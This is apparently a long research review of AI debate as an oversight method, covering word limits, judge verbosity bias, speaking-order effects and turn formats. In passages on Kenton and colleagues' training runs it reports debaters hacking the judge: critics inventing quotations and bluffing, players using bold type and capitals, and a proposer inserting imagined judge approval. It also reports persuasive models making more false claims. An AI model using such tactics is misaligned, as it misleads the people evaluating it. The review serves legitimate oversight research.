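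Some of that rise may be legitimate, since a longer argument has room for more quotations. The ratings also measure persuasiveness, so they don't show how many wrong verdicts the extra words caused. But after reading the debates, Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge was rating long arguments as more skilful than they were. From then on they asked for 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150. The target had to be well below the maximum because models are poor at counting words, and Claude sometimes overshot by 70.

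Consultants were also limited to 300 words per argument, so no transcript of either kind exceeded 900 words. Debate's earlier lead over consultancy might have come from its longer transcripts, but it kept that lead when the lengths were equal.

People seem less sensitive to length than model judges are. In one of Khan and colleagues' pilots, human judges read arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words and gave 578 verdicts on 32 questions. Accuracy after non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% in this pilot and all their other experiments with GPT-4 models, so tripling the length changed accuracy by at most six points. In a survey of 16 judges, nine said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference.

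The log-odds model from the start of this report shows how length bias affects a debate. Suppose the correct side has a truth advantage of 0.85, and a side gains 0.5 each time it doubles its length. At equal lengths, the correct side wins 70% of the time. If the wrong side writes four times as much, it gains 1.0 and the correct side wins only 46% of the time. If both sides write four times as much, the figure returns to 70%, but whichever side cuts back first lowers its chance of winning. Two debaters in the same role would therefore both write up to the limit, and the judge would read four times as much for the same accuracy.

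A proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. Because their roles differ, there is no reason to expect the judge's bias towards long solutions to cancel out its bias towards long critiques.

### Training a critic with and without a limit

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how this bias can affect training. A single model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, and a weaker judge votes eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A longer critique that wins one more vote raises the critic's reward by 0.125, whether or not the critique is true.

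In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to win on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to verbosity bias. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They published no figures for the preliminary runs, so it is hard to say how much of the critic's success came from length and how much from better tricks.

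A critic that nearly always wins also leaves the proposer with little to learn from. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and the proposer wins only 2% of debates. Even if all of those wins go to correct solutions, a correct solution wins less than 3% of the time, so being right raises the proposer's expected reward by less than 0.03.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and left the solution unlimited. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced a player's reward in proportion to how far the player exceeded it.

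The length penalty was probably necessary, because training overrode other instructions and would probably have overridden a request for brevity too. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and stops after one decisive point, while an alternative prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained under either prompt ended up equally adversarial, and both learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In another test, a proposer told to give a wrong answer started with much lower accuracy but rose to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

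With limits in place, training remained stable and produced these results on problems held back from training:

| What determines the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. Kenton and colleagues divide debate's gain by the gap between that result and the result without a critic:

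$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap, but the gain was only about two percentage points. The 45% figure also depends on a single run with the true answers. If that run had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak accuracy is really higher than the peak without a critic. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They give more weight to accuracy staying near its peak.

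They also used the run with a 100-word limit to check whether both players were still learning. They matched each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and did the same for each critic. Proposers kept improving for about the first 40% of training, and critics for about the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly steady. There was no clear sign of the cycle the 2018 paper warned about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then have to relearn how.

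Debate was stable, but it took more steps to reach its peak because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

The experiment provides little evidence about which limit is best. Kenton and colleagues pooled the four debate runs, one for each limit and one with a different prompt, because the runs had similar peaks. Anything from 50 to 150 words therefore seems to work on these problems. The danger may begin not far above 150 words, since at that limit the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

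### What fits into a hundred words

A short critique can expose a subtle error. One problem in the experiment asks for the smallest product of two expressions that add to 8. The proposer worked out a lower bound for one of the expressions and assumed the expression could reach it. Its answer was about 15.86, but the correct answer is about 15.97. The critic replied in roughly 70 words that at this bound a certain cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem needs three positive ones. The judge did the algebra, found the critic was right and rejected the solution.

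Bluffs can be just as short. On another problem, the proposer correctly found both values of a number that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge rechecked the derivation and dismissed the objection.

In both cases, the judge wrote far more than the critic. The critic showed the judge where to look, and the judge did the checking. A tight limit suits this arrangement because pointing to an error takes fewer words than proving it is one. The limit works much less well when the judge can't do the checking.

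Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a length limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth, even when a longer explanation would plausibly help the judge. They call finding less restrictive ways to balance the game essential future work.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues held the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when rewarded for labelling them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It evidently could tell good solutions from bad ones but struggled to get the judge to agree. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. The length limit may also have contributed.

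### A judge who cannot do the checking

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see what happens when it depends more on the debaters. They turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They then compared training with no critique, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

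With the weakened judge, each added turn kept the verdicts more closely correlated with the truth and made the proposer more accurate. Both measures were highest with a rebuttal, which made the proposer almost as accurate as the one produced by the normal judge without a rebuttal. Preliminary runs had found no benefit from adding a rebuttal with the normal judge, because its performance was already holding up.

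The rebuttal did not make the weakened judge as good as the normal one. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth started lower and then fell about as fast as the normal judge's did without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than the starting level. This fits the earlier point that a poor judge can still give a useful reward if correct solutions win more often than wrong ones.

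Even with the word limit, the weakened judge's critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. It also used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. Without a rebuttal, the judge was easily swayed.

When the proposer could reply, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, but the proposer also used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentatively positive sign for extra turns, though they admit these were not the behaviours they had hoped to see.

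Software could easily prevent some of this by removing bold type and capitals before the judge reads anything. It could also expose invented quotations by checking each one against the solution, as Khan and colleagues' tool checked quotations against the story. Neither measure would catch a false claim that the proposer had misread the problem. The rebuttal gave the proposer both more words and a chance to answer, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

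### Limiting the solution as well

The proposer can pad its answer too. In one transcript from late in training without a critic, the problem is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The proposer assumes that the ninth letter is still to come and will be typed first, and gets 128. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter may already have been typed or may arrive later in the afternoon. The proposer then adds imagined comments in which the critic and the judge approve of each step, and calls the problem an "easy win". The actual judge accepted the answer of 128.

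A word limit would have cut the imagined approval, but the false assumption would still have fit because it takes only a sentence. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar by making the proposer write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. They expected short steps to be easier to judge, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training without a critic. They speculate that the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

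The length limits that worked therefore applied to a critic facing a proposer. Short steps did nothing to stop judge hacking when no critic was there to point out the wrong step.

### When people have more room, or less time

In November 2017, Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters, which created a natural experiment on length. Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019), in *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, treated the change as a break in a time series and compared political discussion before and after it. Replies to politicians became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, according to the researchers' summary in Penn Today, *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*.

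*Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a study in which researchers looked for the qualities of an ideal political debate, including clarity, reasons for opinions, facts or links, and a real exchange of ideas. More space apparently led people to explain themselves more and insult each other less. Lelkes warned against extending the result to other platforms, which differ from Twitter in many other ways.

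For AI debate, the result mainly concerns very tight limits. At about six characters per word, including spaces, the old limit allowed around 23 words and the new one around 47. Even the longer tweet is slightly shorter than the tightest critique in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. There may be a minimum length below which a writer can state a position but not support it, and the old limit may have been below that minimum. The study doesn't cover the other end of the range, where verbosity becomes a problem. It also measured how people wrote, and politer replies don't necessarily give readers more accurate beliefs.

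When debate rules limit time instead of words, debaters can fit more in by speaking faster. In American policy debate, a contest between school or college teams, each speech has a fixed number of minutes. Many debaters have responded by "spreading", which means speaking so fast that untrained listeners can barely follow. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute and spreading can exceed 300, so an eight-minute speech can hold more than 2,400 words instead of about 1,200.

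Speaking fast helps a team win because judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded. If a team makes ten arguments in the time its opponents need to answer seven, three go unanswered. The opponents' best response is to speak faster too. Judges have adapted by taking detailed notes on every argument, so judging now requires training.

Under the rule in the 2018 proposal for AI debate, an agent can win by refuting a single point. If the judge applies this rule, each additional weak argument gives the opponent another target. A length limit then matters less, because debaters already have a reason to make only claims they can defend. They lose that reason if the judge has a verbosity bias, because such a judge is not applying the rule.

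### More claims, and more false ones

Debaters can't get around a text limit by speaking faster, but they can still pack more claims into the same space. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects human readers. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies and counted the factual claims in each conversation.

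An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

GPT-4o was less accurate when it made more claims. When instructed to provide facts, the March 2025 version made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. An opponent would therefore have had at least nine false claims to find in the first case and about two in the second.

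The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims apparently did not help the model persuade readers, but readers did not penalise them either.

Optimising for persuasiveness had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had open models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used another model to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive, much like best-of-N selection in debate experiments. The chosen replies were 2.3 points more persuasive and contained more claims, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A debater trained against a judge with the same preferences would probably also learn to make more claims, with a smaller share of them accurate.

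In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI persuaders with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote more than five times as much per message and replied almost at once. The researchers then limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. They also gave many of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

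| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Factual claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 points |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. Since it limited length and speed together, the result can't show which mattered more. A written debate with fixed turns already removes the advantage of speed, so a debate designer would want to know the effect of length alone.

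The averages also suggest that the AI partly compensated by writing more densely. Unrestricted conversations averaged 6.5 turns and about 1,900 words, with roughly two claims per 100 words. Restricted conversations averaged 6.4 turns and about 350 words, with more than three claims per 100 words. The limit removed over 80% of the words but only about two thirds of the claims, which is evidence for both possibilities, that it cut padding and that it packed more into each remaining sentence.

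The number of claims explained most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups in the study as a whole, but at similar message lengths something else evidently mattered too. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching had raised the number of claims the debaters made by 54% without making them significantly more persuasive. The restricted AI hadn't been trained to win under the limit, and a model with that training might use its 55 words better.

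People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This is worrying for a judge who listens to a single AI. The persuaders in these studies had no opponent, whereas a debate includes one whose job is to point out false claims.

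The length of a refutation determines whether the opponent can do that job within the limit. Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and refuting it takes 40. With 150 words each, a dishonest debater can make ten claims and its opponent can refute three. A judge who counts unrefuted claims will favour the dishonest debater, who has seven, while a judge who asks whether any important claim has been refuted will favour the opponent. Raising the limit to 600 words would not help the judge who counts, because the dishonest debater could then make 40 claims and the opponent could refute 15, leaving 25 unrefuted.

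A designer could therefore limit the number of claims instead of the number of words. The critic might name one error and then explain it at whatever length it needs. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt asks for a single decisive error, but nothing in the reward enforces this. To enforce it, a person or another model would have to decide what counts as one claim, and a debater could learn to exploit that decision too.

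Another option is to limit what the judge has to read. In the format that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, the proposer may write at any length because the judge looks only at the step the critic disputes. Kenton and colleagues' judge instead had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself even after the critic had exposed a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues note that this is much harder than identifying a single faulty step, and that it removes some of the advantage theorists expect from debate.

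## Who speaks first: order effects on the judge

Even with equal word limits, one debater still goes first. The second can benefit from reading the opponent's argument and answering it. Order can also matter when neither debater sees the other's speech, because the judge may reach a different verdict depending on which speech she reads first.

### Primacy and recency

A primacy effect occurs when earlier information influences a final judgement more than later information does, and a recency effect is the reverse. As an example of primacy, people tend to form a better opinion of a stranger when they hear about the stranger's good traits before the bad ones.

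*Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes the usual way to measure order effects in research on how people learn about causes. Participants see a cause make an outcome more likely in the first half of the experiment and less likely in the second, so the two halves cancel out. If their final judgement is positive, the first half counted for more. To measure order effects in a debate, an experimenter can similarly give the same two speeches to different judges in opposite orders.

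A judge who followed Bayes' rule would show neither effect, because independent pieces of evidence add up to the same log-odds in any order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* uses simulations to show that recency appears when people give too little weight to what they already believed. Suppose a judge starts undecided and keeps only 80% of her previous log-odds each time she updates. Evidence worth +1 log-odds followed by evidence worth −1 leaves her at −0.2, or a probability of 45%. The opposite order leaves her at 55%.

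### A week between the speeches

The psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell ran a classic experiment on order effects in 1959. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material was in one long block and all the defendant's was in another. The researchers varied when people heard each block and when they gave a verdict. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, an open textbook chapter, summarises the results.

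| Delay between the two sides | Delay before the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |

When a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more of the side they had heard last, which probably explains the recency effect. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because both sides' material was equally old by the time of the verdict, and Miller and Campbell found that what people remembered did not account for the change in their opinions. LibreTexts suggests that primacy may come from limited attention, because people form a view early and then follow the rest less closely.

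Miller and Campbell found no order effect when people read both sides in one sitting and decided at once, as a judge of a short AI debate might. This is mildly reassuring, though the result comes from a single lawsuit. In a debate about a long task, a reviewer might spend one week on the first debater's case and the next week on the second's. The second debater may then win partly because the reviewer remembers that case better.

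### How a belief moves

In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives, called the belief-adjustment model. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out the version for judging whether a single claim is true. Let C be the judge's belief in the claim, from 0 to 1, and let s be the strength of a new piece of evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). After the k-th piece,

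$$C_k = C_{k-1} + w_k\,s_k,\qquad w_k=\begin{cases}1-C_{k-1} & \text{if } s_k>0\\ C_{k-1} & \text{if } s_k\le 0\end{cases}$$

Evidence of strength 0.4 therefore moves the judge 40% of the way from her current belief to certainty that the claim is true, and evidence of strength −0.4 moves her 40% of the way to certainty that it is false. If she starts at 0.5 and reads two equally strong opposing speeches, she ends up favoring the side that spoke last.

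| Order | Start | After the first speech | After the second speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The speech against the claim lowers the judge's belief by 0.28 when it comes second but by only 0.20 when it comes first, because the speech for the claim has already raised that belief when it comes second. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. Negative information lowers a belief more, and positive information raises it less, the stronger the belief already is.

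We can calculate the size of the bias. If one speech has strength a for the claim and the other has strength b against it, the judge's final belief differs between the two orders by exactly a × b, whatever she believed at the start. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two speeches on the same side produce no order effect, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt and the fractions multiply to the same result either way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who gather evidence piece by piece. An auditor who finds only reassuring evidence should reach the same conclusion in any order, but a debate judge always hears opposing sides, so the order should affect her conclusion.

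Experiments support the main predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicted. The effects were larger when the conflicting pieces differed more in perceived value, and they persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

This kind of bias can change who wins. Suppose the evidence for a true claim has strength 0.4 and the evidence against it has strength 0.3. The judge's belief in the claim ends at 0.61 if the stronger side speaks last and at 0.49 if it speaks first, so the weaker side narrowly wins when it speaks second.

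The model also predicts that alternating short turns will reduce the bias. If each side cuts its speech of strength 0.4 into four equal parts and the two take turns, the judge ends at 0.48 or 0.52, depending on who speaks first, instead of 0.42 or 0.58. But real debaters don't cut their cases into equal parts, and the calculation leaves out anything a debater gains by replying.

### Judging after each turn, or once at the end

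The worked example assumes that the judge revises her belief after each speech. Hogarth and Einhorn expect this when someone asks her for a judgement after each one, so they predict recency. If she gives only one judgement, after a short and simple series of speeches, they predict primacy, because she starts from the first speech and makes a single adjustment, usually too small, for everything that follows. When the material is complicated, she can't hold all of it in mind until the end, so she updates as she goes even if nobody asks her to, and they again predict recency.

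Under the same equation, fading attention can reverse the bias. Suppose the judge reads the second speech less carefully, so that its strength falls from 0.4 to 0.2. She then ends at 0.56 when the speech for the claim comes first and at 0.44 when it comes second, which is a primacy effect. The bias reverses once the second speech loses about 29% of its strength, so a tired judge and a fresh one could favour opposite sides of the same debate.

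In debate experiments, Michael and colleagues' judges stated their probabilities after every round, while some of Khan and colleagues' judges read a finished transcript. If Hogarth and Einhorn are right, order effects could favor the earlier speaker in one of these settings and the later speaker in the other.

Asking the judge for a verdict partway through may also commit the judge to it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then influenced their final one. This would favour whoever was ahead early, and so work against the recency effect that Hogarth and Einhorn expect from step-by-step judging. Giving a probability may commit the judge less than giving a verdict, but neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested this.

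### Detective debates with human judges

A team at Brown University found a large order effect while testing whether rhetorical tricks sway the judges of AI debates (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person chosen because many readers of the original story had suspected them. The judges had not read the story. Each side gave its account of the scene, then its argument, then a rebuttal, for six turns in all.

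The team wrote one plain debate for each story and then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include a trick. There were four tricks:

- anchoring, or organising the later turns around the facts from the opening
- verbosity, or adding words and an extra supporting reason
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim
- professional-sounding jargon.

Each trick appeared in two versions on each side of each story, which made 68 debates including the four plain ones. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the side using the trick and moved none away. The experiment therefore tests tricks that had already worked on at least one of the models, and the average trick would probably have less effect.

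Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. They chose the first speaker in 67% of debates where that side used a trick and in 50% where its opponent did. The team fitted a statistical model and halved the gap to estimate the average shift towards the side using the trick, which was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each trick. The estimates are also too close together to show that one trick is more dangerous than another.

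Judges were bad at noticing the tricks. About 55% reported some bias in the rewritten debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. Those who correctly identified the side using the trick chose that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%). But they were hardly any better at finding the culprit, perhaps because they discounted the trick even when the side using it was right.

Confidence and experience did not help either. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. People very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity.

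Speaking order made a bigger difference than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%, although these come from only 72 judges.

In the log-odds model with a truth advantage t and a format bias b, the overall figures correspond to a t of about 0.08 and a b of about 0.44 in favour of the first speaker. Taken at face value, speaking first helped a debater more than five times as much as being right. Across both orders, judges found the culprit 51% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

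The chance to reply can explain little of this, because the debaters wrote their opening arguments independently and their rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opponent's position, not its actual words. Judges also had to read all six turns before giving a verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn would expect primacy when people make a single judgement at the end of a short, simple series, though six turns about a crime may be too complicated to count as simple.

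### Was it the order or the story?

The team says it balanced the speaking order, and across the whole experiment the side accusing the culprit did speak first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story. If the two stories where the accusing side spoke first were easier for some other reason, the result would look exactly like an advantage for the first speaker.

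The stories differed a lot. The table shows accuracy among the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed. It also shows how often the six AI models that screened the debates picked the culprit, totalled across each story's 17 debates.

| Story | Side accusing the culprit spoke | Human judges correct | AI models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 51% |
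| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 34% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 71% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 56% |

The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet human accuracy differed by 22 points between them, as much as the whole order effect. Even if order had no influence, one in six random assignments would put the two easiest stories in the group where the correct side speaks first. The team reports a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 369 judges as independent, even though order varied only across four stories.

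The judges' explanations suggest that the stories differed in their physical evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the decisive clue is the marks that high heels left in a carpet. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence there were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others, many of whom suspected a colonel with large pockets. In the two stories where the correct side spoke second, judges relied mainly on physical evidence only three times. The correct side may have done badly in those stories because it lacked similar physical evidence.

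The AI models' results complicate this explanation. The models picked the culprit in 43% of their verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. If the first two stories were easier, the models should have found them easier too. People may favour the first speaker while models favour the second, which would fit a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues in which the second debater had the advantage. Or people and models may find different stories difficult. Running every story in both orders would help distinguish these two possibilities.

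The 8.6-point effect of the tricks doesn't have this problem, because each trick appeared on both sides of every story.

### When the speakers can change their minds

In cooperative multi-agent debate, the debating models also vote on the answer, so an early speaker can influence the other models as well as any reader. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured this in *When Order Matters*, using teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three models took turns for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

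They measured influence on the questions that the stronger and weaker models had answered differently when working alone. If the team's final answer was one of those two, the side that had started with it counted as the winner.

| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the stronger model | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

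Having the stronger model speak first raised its influence by 21 points but raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. Fewer than half the questions involved a disagreement that counted, and the stronger model was sometimes wrong. Both orders scored higher than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%. Order affected influence less when the gap between the two models was larger.

The first speaker's advantage came partly from agents giving way. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable, it won 9.6 points more of the disagreements when speaking last, and the team's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Pairing the less agreeable stronger model with weaker models told to be agreeable gave it the most influence when speaking last, but the team was slightly less accurate than when only the stronger model was instructed.

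Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Zhang and others, who rearranged viewpoints that the agents had written independently and found that later ones had more influence. The results are compatible, because rearranging finished texts changes only the order in which the reader sees them, whereas changing the speaking order also changes what later speakers write. A weaker model that would have given its own answer may adopt the stronger model's answer after reading it.

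Debaters with assigned sides can't be won over by the first speaker, so the first-speaker advantage may not carry over to a debate before a judge. It is more likely to affect a critic who is free to agree with the proposer, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Having the critic solve the problem before reading the proposed solution could reduce the proposer's influence.

### Model judges and the position of an answer

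Position bias is easy to measure in a model judge, because the experimenter can show it the same two texts in the opposite order and it won't remember the first reading. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges this way on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the order was reversed. Judges from the stronger MiniMax M2 series changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%.

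More accurate judges flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight. That suggests better judges will reduce the problem, although the correlation comes from one dataset and two model families. A judge that reverses its verdict when the texts change places is right in only one of the two orders, so a judge that flips on 14.7% of pairs can't average more than about 93% accuracy over both orders.

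These pairs were single responses, not debates. The flip rate shows that order bias can persist even when neither writer has seen the other's text, but it doesn't show which position the judge favors.

The software around a judge can add its own position bias. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, their program recorded a vote for response A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. They did not record how often this happened, and they warn that the experiment's large accuracy gains may not come from deliberation. In debate training, a default like this would reward whichever debater the program labels A. Discarding unreadable verdicts avoids the problem.

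### Swapping the order and averaging

The simplest remedy is to judge every debate in both orders and average the results. In the belief-adjustment example, the two equally strong speeches produced beliefs of 0.42 and 0.58, which average to 0.50. When the true side had strength 0.4 and the false side 0.3, the results were 0.49 and 0.61, which average to 0.55, so the true side wins.

If the bias shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, averaging the log-odds across the two speaking orders removes it completely. In the earlier example, the correct side won 86% of the time in the good slot and 46% in the bad one. Averaging the log-odds recovers the unbiased 70%, while averaging the percentages gives 66%. A trainer who rewards debaters in proportion to the judge's probability would therefore do slightly better to average the log-odds before converting to a probability.

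If the judge gives only a verdict, opposite verdicts under the two orders make a tie. A trainer can split the reward equally or discard the debate on the grounds that order decided it.

Judging everything twice, once in each order, doubles the number of judge calls. Yang and colleagues recommend randomising the order instead, which avoids the extra calls but leaves the bias in each individual reward.

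A human judge who reads a debate a second time, in the opposite order, still remembers the first reading. Researchers therefore have to give each order to different people, so the average describes the group and doesn't correct any one person's verdict. The detective debates would have suited this test well, because their turns depended so little on the opponent's wording that the team could have reversed the order of most of the text without rewriting it.

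Reversing the order of turns in a transcript doesn't work when one turn answers another, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it rebuts. In Khan and colleagues' simultaneous debates, a program can swap the two turns within each round and keep the rounds in order. In a sequential debate, the debaters have to argue again with the other one going first. They will write different speeches, so comparing the two debates mixes the judge's order bias with any advantage the second debater gets from replying.

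When one model proposes a solution and another criticises it, the speaking order can't be reversed in a second debate, because the critic needs something to criticise. Any preference the judge has for the earlier or later speaker therefore always favours the same role. If the critic wins too often, the developer can't tell from the win rate whether the judge favours the last text she reads or the critic is good at misleading her. A partial test is to print the critique above the solution for half of the judgements. The words stay the same, so a consistent change in the verdicts would come from the reading order.

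## Simultaneous or alternating turns, and the advantage of the last word

Two debaters who defend opposing answers can write at the same time or take turns. If they take turns, the second debater reads each of the opponent's arguments before replying, and the opponent cannot answer its final turn. These advantages could help the second debater win even if the judge does not tend to favour whatever she read last.

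### Who can answer whom

Suppose Alice and Bob debate for three rounds, and Alice goes first when turns are sequential. The table shows where the opponent can answer each argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry in opportunities to reply.

| Argument | Replies if turns are simultaneous | Replies if turns are sequential |
|---|---|---|
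| Alice's first | Bob's second and third | Bob's first, second and third |
| Alice's second | Bob's third | Bob's second and third |
| Alice's third | None | Bob's third |
| Bob's first | Alice's second and third | Alice's second and third |
| Bob's second | Alice's third | Alice's third |
| Bob's third | None | None |

In a three-round debate, Alice has three chances to answer Bob whether turns are simultaneous or sequential. Bob's chances rise from three to six when turns are sequential and he speaks second. Over n sequential rounds, Alice has n(n − 1)/2 chances and Bob has n(n + 1)/2, so the relative imbalance shrinks as the debate gets longer. After ten rounds it is 45 to 55, but Alice still can't answer Bob's last turn.

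Simultaneous turns are fairer to the debaters but may be worse for the judge, because they leave two arguments unanswered instead of one. In the earlier log-odds model, a truth advantage of 0.85 with no order bias gave the correct side 70% of verdicts. If sequential replies expose more lies and raise the truth advantage to 1.2, but also give the second speaker a bias of 0.6, the correct side wins 86% of the time when it speaks second and 65% when it speaks first, an average of 75%. An unfair format can therefore be more accurate than a fair one, so evidence that the second debater wins more often isn't enough to decide which format to use.

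### A listener with time for two arguments

Economists have studied the same choice with idealised debaters. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagine a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the question each favour one of the outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five aspects and want opposite outcomes. Each can raise only aspects that really favour their own side, so neither can lie.

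The listener has time for only two arguments. If she had time for three, she could ask one debater for three favourable aspects and get the right answer every time. The five aspects can combine in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the combinations in which the listener chooses wrongly when she uses the best possible rule for each format.

| Who presents the two arguments | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
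|---|---|
| One debater presents both | 4 |
| Each debater presents one, simultaneously | 5 |
| Each debater presents one, sequentially | 3 |

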